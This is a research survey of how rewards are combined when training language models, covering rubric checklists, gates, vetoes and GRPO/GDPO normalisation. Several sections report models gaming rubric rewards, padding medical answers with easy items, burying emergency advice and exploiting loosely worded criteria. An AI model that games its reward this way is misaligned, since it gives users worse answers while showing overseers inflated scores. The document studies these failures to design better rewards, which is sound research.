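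### When a better score lowers the reward

The softmax-weighted mean can reward an agent for doing worse, because it can fall when a score rises. With the parameter t at −5, scores of 0.1 and 1 give a total of 0.110. If the agent lets the higher score drop to 0.5, the total rises to 0.148. The total is highest, at 0.156, when the agent lowers that score to about 0.36.

Writing S for the total and p_i for the weight on score x_i, the slope is

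∂S/∂x_i = p_i · (1 + t(x_i − S)).

The 1 in the brackets is the direct benefit of a higher score, and the other term comes from the change in the weights. When t is negative, the slope is negative for any score more than 1/|t| above the total. That threshold is 0.2 when t is −5, and about 0.06 at the outer value of −17 that HetGPS reached. When t is positive, the slope is negative for any score more than 1/t below the total.

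When t = 5 and the scores are (1, 0.1, 0.1), the total is 0.980. The slope is therefore negative for any score below about 0.78, so slightly improving either neglected task lowers the reward.

The softmax-weighted mean is not always Schur-convex for positive t, despite the claim by Amir and colleagues, and the same formula explains why. At t = 5, the more uneven list (1, 0.2, 0) scores 0.979, slightly less than (1, 0.1, 0.1). Among scores more than 2/t below the weighted mean, higher scores have lower slopes, which Schur-convexity rules out. At (1, 0.2, 0), the slopes for 0.2 and 0 are −0.052 and −0.026. Raising one neglected task from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore reduces the weighted mean by more than lowering the other from 0.1 to 0 increases it.

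Log-sum-exp and the power means do not have this fault. The slope of log-sum-exp is p_i, which is always positive, and the slope of a power mean M with exponent t is (1/n)·(x_i/M)^(t−1), which is positive as long as the scores are. When the better score drops from 1 to 0.5 in the first example, log-sum-exp at t = −5 falls from 0.098 to 0.075, and the geometric mean falls from 0.316 to 0.224. Log-sum-exp also ranks (1, 0.2, 0) above (1, 0.1, 0.1) at t = 5, as a Schur-convex function should.

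A positive slope can still be too small to help an agent learn. For scores of 0.1 and 1, log-sum-exp at t = −5 has a slope of only 0.011 with respect to the better score, so improving that score further barely raises the agent's reward.

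## Why can a language model score higher on a checklist and answer worse?

A weighted sum lets a model make up for missing the most important item on a checklist by meeting several easy ones, so its score can rise while its answers become less useful. The clearest evidence comes from medical advice, where a small language model trained on checklists covered more of the items but scored less than half as well as it had before training on separate criteria written by physicians.

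### How a checklist becomes a reward

A program can test whether code runs, but not whether medical advice is sound. Researchers therefore write a checklist of weighted criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt and have a second language model judge which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned these judgements into a training reward for medical and scientific questions.

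The most common reward is a weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + ... + w_m·s_m) / W.

Here s_i is 1 if the judge finds criterion i met and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the positive weights. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and a total below 0 counts as 0. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Compensation means making up for failure on one criterion with success on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes it to the fixed rate at which a sum rewards each criterion. If the model meets criterion i with probability p_i, and we ignore the floor at 0, the expected reward is (w₁p₁ + ... + w_m·p_m)/W. Raising p_i by 0.1 adds 0.1·w_i/W to the expected reward, no matter how hard the criterion is or what else the answer gets right.

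In one of the study's training prompts, a user has been in a car accident and asks about neck and abdominal pain. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, has a weight of 8. An answer that leaves out the warning signs can therefore recover most of the lost score by repeating that the pain followed the accident.

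The reward therefore favours adding facts when a model recalls them easily but has weak clinical judgement. The researchers argue this about the reward, but do not claim to prove that training will have this effect.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, for 300 steps with three random seeds and tested it on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on two measures. Rubric coverage uses criteria specific to each conversation, the same kind as in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that were not used in training. One of these is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

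Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the smaller model and saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long, averaging 11,700 characters against 3,000. When told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another answer, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising a call to the emergency services.

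The researchers also had two models compare answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 94%. The decline is therefore not limited to the physicians' criteria.

The size of the loss is less certain. It was 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the one used in training. No clinician scored these answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the physicians was 0.62 (balanced F1), close to the average physician's 0.65.

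### Reading the incentive before training

If the reward itself favours padding, this should be visible before any training. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded the change in the weighted sum, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
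| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the key advice changed the reward less than rewording the answer did. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the advice and names one extra item gains 6.4 points.

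The same test helps explain differences between subjects. Science rubrics required substantive steps, such as deriving a threshold energy, so naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Unrequested material still added 10.8 points. On a second measure of appropriateness, which applies the same four criteria to every subject, the trained models lost 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue.

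Writing is an exception to this pattern. Unrequested material added 18.9 points to the reward, more than in science, yet appropriateness rose by 16.0. The researchers don't explain why. The edit test can reveal a bad incentive, but it isn't enough to predict how much harm training will do.

### Which changes restore appropriateness?

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

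| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a weak KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
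| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Cutting answers by 42% recovered only 1.1 points, which suggests that length explains little of the drop. The researchers also tripled the weights of critical criteria, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness stayed at about 25.

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its untrained version. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. Raising the coefficient to 0.04 restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly because the model changed little.

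The ranking of the training methods stayed almost the same when another model judged the finished answers, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This doesn't check the judge that supplied the reward.

Only the last two rows of the table show changes to how the verdicts become a reward, with the criteria and their wording left alone. In one, the judge counts a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them, which recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. In the other, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single score from 1 to 10, which recovered nearly 40%. Both had higher coverage than adding up separate verdicts. This is the best evidence that this adding up caused part of the loss.

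The training data did not cause the worse answers. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate example answers that had scored well on rubrics, coverage improved and appropriateness rose to 66.3, higher than with the untrained model or any of the rewards they tested. But the fine-tuned models lost accuracy on other subjects. Qwen3-8B, for example, dropped 12 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

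### Groups that must be met in full

The researchers' own remedy, ProRubric, divides each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria and rewrites each group as one description. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group.

Write q_i = 1 if the answer meets a desirable criterion or avoids a listed fault, and q_i = 0 otherwise. The score of group k is the product of its q_i, and the reward is

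R = (v₁ × score of group 1 + ... + v_K × score of group K) / (v₁ + ... + v_K),

where v_k is the sum of the group's original weights, ignoring minus signs. With yes-or-no verdicts, the product equals the minimum. ProRubric is therefore a nested aggregator with a minimum inside and a weighted mean outside.

If the model meets each criterion independently with probability p_i, the slope of the expected reward with respect to p_i is

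(group k's share of the total weight) × (the product of the other probabilities in group k).

Suppose a group has one hard criterion, which the model meets with probability 0.3, and two easy ones, which it meets with probability 0.9 each. As a fraction of the group's share, progress on the hard criterion is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and progress on an easy one is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Under a sum with equal weights, progress on any of the three is worth 0.33. Grouping therefore gives the most reward for progress on the criterion the model usually misses.

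This fails when a group has two rare criteria. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, progress on either rare criterion is worth only 0.045. The model meets the whole group about once in 440 answers. Training used eight answers per prompt, so in about 98% of cases all eight would fail the group, leaving the algorithm no information about which came closest.

A high score in one group can also still make up for a low score in another. In the car-accident example, recognising the emergency has a weight of 59, listing possible causes 118, describing the expected tests 36 and communicating clearly 20. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174/233, or about 75%, of the full reward. Listing possible causes counts twice as much as recognising the emergency because grouping keeps the total weights from the original checklist.

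Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge reads the description and returns one verdict per group, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the judge applies it.

In the edit test, grouping the original criteria without rewording them changed the reward for naming an item from +7.3 to −0.3. With ProRubric, an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points instead of raising it by 0.3. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points. One likely reason is that many of the untrained answers had already failed the relevant group and could not lose more points there.

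### What grouping recovers

ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, compared with 26.0 and 32.1 for the weighted sum. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the sum. Across seven tests in medicine, science, dialogue and writing, the smaller model averaged 1.3 points higher with ProRubric than with the sum (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4). ProRubric did worse than the sum on research questions whose rubrics reward broad coverage, scoring 61.1 against 62.9.

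The successful versions all stopped scoring each criterion separately. The strict all-or-nothing rule does not explain the improvement, because a version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3 on appropriateness, and one without most of the failure clauses scored 34.5. The researchers therefore don't claim that requiring every criterion is the best rule.

Merging everything into a single group gave an appropriateness of 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. For about two thirds of the prompts, all eight answers then received the same reward, so the model had less to learn from.

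ProRubric still scored 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, and adding material could still earn more reward by completing another group. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's medical answers over the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided cases, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

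The researchers see this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the criteria in the detailed rubrics. Adding the weak KL penalty to ProRubric gave a more attractive compromise, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. The sum with the same penalty scored 27.9 and 27.7.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote ProRubric's group descriptions and also judged the final answers, which could have favoured the method. When another model wrote the descriptions, appropriateness changed by less than two points in the one seed tested. Grouping the criteria word for word needs no new descriptions, so its gain does not depend on how a model rewrote them.

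In science, however, word-for-word grouping recovered at most 3.2 points on the second measure of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the new wording mattered as well as the aggregator.

### Are the checklists incomplete?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a similar reversal but attributed it to rubrics that leave important faults unspecified. They used a panel of three leading models to compare a medical model before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with a rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without one.

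They distinguish this from errors by the training judge, which may mark criteria as met when stronger judges don't. Throughout training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family recheck the verdicts to measure these errors, and it drops criteria at random to try to reduce them. A more accurate judge helps with these errors, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

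Incomplete rubrics are not the whole explanation, because the word-for-word grouping experiment raised appropriateness without adding any criteria. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports a result that supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers added one general criterion to every checklist: the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

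| Change to the weighted sum | Appropriateness | Points recovered, out of 28.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group the criteria word for word | 34.9 | 8.9 |
| Add the general criterion | 34.2 | 8.2 |
| Use ProRubric | 36.8 | 10.8 |
| Use ProRubric and add the general criterion | 43.1 | 17.1 |

Adding one criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping, and combining that criterion with ProRubric helped more than either. The researchers exclude this result from their main case because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. That overlap is a good reason not to count the result as a success for ProRubric, but the result is still evidence about the cause of the collapse. It weakens their claim that the collapse persists unless the aggregator changes. Both explanations appear to be partly right.

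The general criterion may have worked mainly by discouraging long answers. The training judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised that share to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

ProRubric's failure clauses also make the two explanations harder to tell apart. A clause against delaying urgent care changes how the criteria combine and adds a requirement that the original checklist may have lacked.

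### Gates and vetoes

A designer who knows which criteria are essential can prevent compensation more directly. A gate sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion, and a veto does the same if an answer shows a forbidden behaviour.

Suppose a checklist has one essential criterion, E, and three easy ones, A, B and C, all weighted equally. The table compares a plain sum, a grouped reward that pairs E with A and B with C, and a gate on E.

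| Criteria met | Weighted sum | Groups | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E and A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only E | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The sum gives the highest reward to the answer that misses E. Grouping ties that answer with the one that meets E and A. Only the gate ranks both answers that meet E above the one that doesn't.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a gate to train models that answer questions about images. Each rubric criterion is either essential or additional and gets a score between 0 and 1. The content reward is a weighted sum of these scores, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Additional criteria therefore can't offset a clear failure on an essential one.

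The gate is less strict than it appears because Yu and colleagues rescale the scores within each group of sampled answers before applying it. With a threshold of 0.5, raw scores of 0.1 and 0.3 on an essential criterion become 0 and 0.5, so the better answer passes even though its raw score was below the threshold. This gives the model something to learn from when every answer is poor, but it again allows some compensation between criteria.

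With three sets of training data, the method raised the average over 15 visual benchmarks to between 77.7 and 78.2, compared with between 76.4 and 77.4 for training only on whether the final answer was correct. The two methods also differed in how they checked and rescaled criteria, so these results don't show how much the gate contributed.

The evidence for vetoes is more direct. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates its rubrics during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1 and looks for signs that the model has exploited a criterion. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script, and the model wrote Python code. The judge then added a constraint that the script must be for a broadcast.

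If r is the average over all the criteria, the reward with a veto is

R = r × (the product of the scores on the added constraints).

Each constraint scores 1 or 0, so violating any of them makes the reward zero. Li, Song and colleagues compared this reward with one that treats the constraints as ordinary items in the average. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with each reward, using a version of their system that only repairs exploited criteria.

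| Test | Constraints averaged | Constraints as vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| InfoBench (detailed instructions) | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| FollowBench (consecutive levels of constraints met) | 2.80 | 2.91 |

The veto did better on every test, which supports the view that averaging lets a model offset a violation. But a veto also makes a mistaken constraint more damaging, because a good answer that breaks it gets no credit. The reference answers reduced this risk. In an audit, human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions when the judge had a reference answer and 67.1% when it did not.

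Gates and vetoes can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If all the sampled answers to a prompt fail an essential criterion, all their rewards are zero. A similar problem arises when an aggregator takes the minimum across tasks and one task is impossible.

*RUBAS* (2026) uses a milder form in training AI agents to act safely. Its reward is a weighted average of several scores, each itself a weighted average of criteria. If the agent breaks a strict rule, the affected score takes a penalty value instead of the whole reward being set to zero. The agent can still earn credit on the other scores, but that credit may also offset the violation.

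A fixed gate may be too crude when some criteria matter only if the answer meets others. For example, an explanation of how to take a medicine deserves little credit if the medicine is the wrong one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a graph of these dependencies for each rubric, so that an answer doesn't earn credit for a detail if it fails that detail's prerequisite. The graph is more precise than one gate, but a person or model has to specify the dependencies correctly.

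### Equal weights without equal influence

Even when compensation is acceptable, a weighted sum may not give criteria the influence the designer intended. Instead of a yes or no, the judge often gives a graded score based on how much more probability it assigns to "yes" than to "no", so a confident judgement produces a large positive or negative score. Clearer criteria therefore have scores that vary more, and they can affect the total more than their weights suggest.

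In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the reward gain Δ_k of criterion k as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. When the reward is an equally weighted average over K criteria, meeting criterion k raises it by Δ_k/K on average. A criterion with twice another's gain therefore has twice the influence, despite the equal weights. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9.

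We can write each score as D = a_k + Δ_k·Y + ε. Here a_k is the average score when an answer doesn't meet the criterion, Y is 1 if this answer truly meets it and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining variation in the judge's score. The difference in reward between answers i and j then has three parts:

R_i − R_j = B + G + E.

- B is the average gain times the difference in how many criteria the two answers meet, divided by K.
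- G is the effect of unequal gains. It is positive if the criteria that only i meets have more excess gain in total than those that only j meets, where excess gain means gain above the average.
- E is the difference in the remaining variation, averaged over the criteria.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 9 and 9, for an average of 16. Answer i meets the second and third, and answer j meets only the first. Then B = 16/3 = 5.33, because i meets one more criterion. The excess gains are 14, −7 and −7, so G = (−7 − 7 − 14)/3 = −9.33. If there is no other variation, the difference in reward is B + G = −4, so j gets the higher reward even though it meets fewer criteria.

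In tests with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, a dataset with known verdicts for each criterion, the reward correctly ordered 99.0% of pairs when G was positive but only 86.4% when it was negative. Rescaling each criterion so that its gain was 1 made the reward less accurate, even though Fan, Wu and colleagues used the true verdicts, which a designer would not normally have. The share of prompts for which the reward ranked every answer correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, and on a second dataset it fell from 14.9% to 12.4%.

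Rescaling removes G but can increase E. A judge error of 3 points becomes 0.1 after division by a gain of 30, but 0.33 after division by a gain of 9. Criteria with small gains are often hard to judge, so equalising the criteria's influence gives more weight to the judge's least reliable verdicts.

Their alternative, dual-center clipping, limits extreme scores without equalising the gains:

1. Collect the judge's scores on all criteria for all sampled answers to a prompt, and sort them.
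2. Split the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split with the smallest total distance from each cluster's median.
3. Raise any score below the lower median to that median, and reduce any score above the upper median to that one.
4. Average the scores as usual.

In the example, suppose the scores are −15 or 15 on the first criterion and −4.5 or 4.5 on the others. The medians are −4.5 and 4.5, so clipping reduces the first criterion's range to match the others'. Answer i now averages 1.5 and answer j −1.5, which is the right order.

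On PointRubric, clipping raised the share of completely correct rankings from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral-7B as the judge, and from 84.9% to 85.4% with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. Switching to the stronger judge helped far more than clipping did. On a separate test set, with equal weights and the stronger judge, Fan, Wu and colleagues' method scored 81.0% and the unclipped average scored 81.6%, although they state that their method was best on all ranking measures.

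The benefit of clipping was larger in training. Mistral-7B was trained on writing tasks, with three seeds per reward, and evaluated on WritingBench. It scored 43.3 before this training, 45.8 after training on unclipped scores, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores.

Yes-or-no criteria can also have unequal influence. A criterion that every sampled answer meets adds the same amount to all their rewards, so it can't help to rank them, however large its weight. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from educational testing to estimate how well each criterion separates good answers from poor ones. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, the method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than standard training.

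Both methods still let an answer compensate for failing one criterion by meeting others. In the standard form of the testing model, the estimate of quality depends on a weighted sum of the verdicts. Fan, Wu and colleagues define the correct ranking by the number of criteria an answer meets. If the first criterion in an example like theirs were an emergency referral and the other two were minor details, clipping would move the answer without the referral into first place.

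## Why does training on several rewards at once often improve only some of them?

A model usually learns the easiest goal first, which sometimes hinders progress on a harder one. The designer's weights often fail to prevent this, partly because the training algorithm rescales the scores before using them. This rescaling, or normalisation, is another layer of aggregation, and it can change how much each reward and each prompt counts. It usually comes with the algorithm, and designers seldom choose it for the incentives it creates.

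### From rewards to advantages

Many language models learn through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). With several rewards, the usual procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards, with weights if the designer has set any.
3. It subtracts the group's mean total from each answer's total.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals. This gives the answer's advantage.
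5. It makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation in step 4 removes the size of the gap between the answers' total rewards, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO*. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two yes-or-no rewards. If the first answer meets neither goal and the second meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, so training reinforces meeting both goals no more than meeting one.

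This loss affects comparisons between groups. Within a single group, the answer with the highest total still gets the highest advantage. For example, three answers with totals of 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1, 0 and 1.

GDPO, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results, instead of adding the rewards first. When the totals are (0, 1), only one reward varies, and the better answer gets an advantage of 0.71. When they are (0, 2), both rewards vary and each contributes 0.71, so the better answer gets 1.41. GDPO then divides all the advantages in the batch, the set of prompts processed together, by their common standard deviation. Within a batch, the better answer in the second case therefore still has twice the advantage of the better answer in the first.

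With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO can separate answers whose totals tie only if another answer in the group has a different total. For example, if four answers score (1, 0, 0, 1) on one reward and (0, 1, 0, 0) on the other, the first two both total 1, but GDPO gives them 0.37 and 0.63 before the batch step. If every answer has the same total, one reward rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so their normalised scores cancel. This happens in the example Liu and colleagues give of GDPO separating tied answers, where three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every answer.

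### What GDPO changed in practice

In the first experiment, two small models learned to call external tools. One reward was based on the calls and the other on the format of the output. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO over five runs. Its share of correctly formatted outputs was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. With GDPO instead of GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

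A simpler remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation, which makes the two advantages in the example 0.5 and 1. The smaller model trained this way reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% on format.

In the second experiment, three models solved maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives the results on AIME, a hard maths competition.

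| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both made the models' answers shorter, and both reduced accuracy on AIME, though GDPO reduced it less. Across all five maths tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in ten. GRPO was more accurate in four, by less than a point each time.

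In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model to write code. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO raised the pass rate on four test sets by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about the same, and GDPO's advantage was in length and errors. On CodeContests, for example, it reduced overlong answers from 19.3% to 15.8% and faulty programs from 3.9% to 2.5%.

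### Why lowering a weight may do little

In the maths experiment, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO later recovered more of the lost correctness than the other method.

A designer might respond by lowering the weight on the length reward. When Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

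Normalisation explains part of this. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, but some are short. Only the length reward varies, so it alone determines the advantages. Under GRPO, cutting its weight from 1 to 0.25 divides both the differences between the answers' total rewards and the standard deviation of those rewards by 4, so the advantages don't change. GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward within the group, so the lower weight does shrink the advantages at that stage. But if length is the only reward that varies in most of the batch, the final rescaling undoes much of the reduction.

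A more effective change was to give the length reward only for correct answers. This works like the checklist gates, and it also removes the problem just described, because a group of wrong answers no longer gets any reward for brevity. The table shows the effect on AIME for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which solved 55.4% of the problems before training.

| Length reward | GRPO, correct | GRPO, too long | GDPO, correct | GDPO, too long |
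|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, GDPO improved on the untrained model in both respects, though with a looser length limit. Lowering the weight on length now also steadily increased the number of overlong answers.

### Outside tests of GDPO

Several teams have since compared GDPO with plain summing while developing their own methods. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) and *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) report results for both goals. In the table, the second goal is correct format for tool calling and staying within the length limit for maths. Zheng and colleagues' maths results were measured early in training, after 50 steps.

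| Test | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, GDPO | Second goal, summed | Second goal, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, tool calling, 1.5B | 48.5% | 50.4% | 81.0% | 97.1% |
| Zheng, tool calling, 3B | 52.6% | 53.7% | 88.8% | 96.6% |
| Zheng, maths, 7B | 58.3% | 57.5% | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| Jiang, tool calling, 3B | 51.0% | 52.7% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Jiang, tool calling, 7B | 58.4% | 60.1% | 76.4% | 68.1% |
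| Jiang, maths, 4B | 39.0% | 13.4% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Jiang, maths, 8B | 46.3% | 14.7% | 98.7% | 100.0% |

The gain in tool calling holds up fairly well, but the gain in maths accuracy does not. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GDPO left both models less accurate than before training. When they normalised each reward separately but omitted GDPO's final batch step, accuracy was 38.8% and 45.4%, close to plain summing. This suggests that the batch step caused the collapse. However, Liu and colleagues had found that some runs failed to converge without that step. The two teams used different models and settings, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

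Other comparisons show small or mixed differences. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO on average at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest. In tool calling, He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found GDPO 1.3 points ahead of GRPO with a 1.5B model and 0.7 points behind with a 3B model.

### Rewards that vary in few groups

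A reward has no influence in a group where all the answers score the same on it. Zheng and colleagues show that this leaves an imbalance between rewards in GDPO. They measure a reward's influence by the sum of its squared advantages over the batch. Because of normalisation, each group of G answers adds G − 1 to this sum if the reward varies within the group, and zero otherwise. A reward's influence is therefore proportional to the share of groups in which it varies.

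For a yes-or-no reward that each answer earns with probability p, that share is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a model meets a goal with probability p, the chance that a group of four responses includes both successes and failures is 88% at p = 0.5, 19% at p = 0.95 and 4% at p = 0.99. A goal that the model nearly always meets or nearly always misses therefore loses most of its influence, even if its weight stays the same, because the responses in a group rarely differ on it.

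Zheng and colleagues' method, DARA (density-aware reward aggregation), multiplies each reward's advantages by √(d_max/d), where d is the share of groups in which that reward varies and d_max is the largest such share among the rewards. If one of two rewards varies in 80% of groups and the other in 20%, DARA doubles the second reward's advantages. In their maths experiments, they capped the multiplier at 5.

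One version applies the multiplier to all advantages. This can be harmful when goals conflict, because it also increases the penalty on a correct answer that is too long. A second version therefore multiplies only the positive advantages.

DARA mainly made training faster. In tool calling with the 1.5B model, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. In maths, the two versions of DARA reached 99% length compliance in 41% to 65% fewer steps than GDPO. When Zheng and colleagues added a third reward, for short reasoning, to the tool-calling task, format compliance fell from 97.1% to 94.4% under GDPO but only from 97.6% to 97.4% under the first version of DARA.

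Final tool-calling accuracy differed little from GDPO's, by −0.03 to +0.8 points. After 50 steps of maths training on the 7B model, only 1.1% of the first version's answers were overlong, compared with 6.8% of GDPO's, but it was 1.5 points less accurate. The second version was 0.9 points more accurate than GDPO, and 3.7% of its answers were overlong. No outside team appears to have repeated these tests.

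### Rewards that measure the same thing

If two rewards tend to rise and fall together, adding them counts their common part twice. Suppose three equally weighted rewards have the same spread, the first two always agree, and the third is unrelated to them. The quality measured by the first two then gets twice the weight of the quality measured by the third. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, by Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), analyses this effect in tool-calling runs, where overlap between the rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of the sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. Much of the overlap came from gates that set every secondary reward to zero when accuracy was zero, so a gate that solves one weighting problem can create another.

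The WAS-PO method first converts the normalised rewards into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the originals, a step called whitening. It then applies the designer's weights to these components.

Whitening can turn a reward into a penalty. For two rewards with weights a > b and correlation ρ, the weight that ends up on the second reward is

½ · [(a + b)/√(1 + ρ) − (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)].

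The effective weight on the format reward is negative when the correlation ρ between the two rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), where a and b are the original weights on correctness and format. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so training favours correct answers that break the format over correct answers that follow it.

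Olaleye and colleagues saw this in a maths experiment. The correctness and format rewards were almost identical at the start, but during training the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

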